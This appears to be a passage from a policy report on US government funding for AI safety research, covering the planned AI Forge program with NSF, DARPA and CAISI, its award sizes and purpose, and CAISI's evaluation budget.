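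The foundation has since archived the program. In 2026 it joined the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the testing center CAISI in planning AI Forge, which would fund university research on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. Granted AI, a company that helps researchers find grants, put the awards at $750,000 to $3 million. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan had recommended a program on the same three subjects.

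Those subjects match idea 7 better than most of the earlier projects did, but AI Forge's stated purpose is different. Erwin Gianchandani, an official at the National Science Foundation, said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities for the benefit of U.S. national security" (NSF). Muehlhauser feared that safety funding might advance capabilities by accident. Whether AI Forge advances them will depend on its rules for choosing projects, and an exclusion like the 2023 program's would help prevent that.

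Model evaluation, the third subject in idea 7, depends partly on CAISI's budget, which is $15 million a year according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The $100 million in the Great American AI Act would be a ceiling, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.
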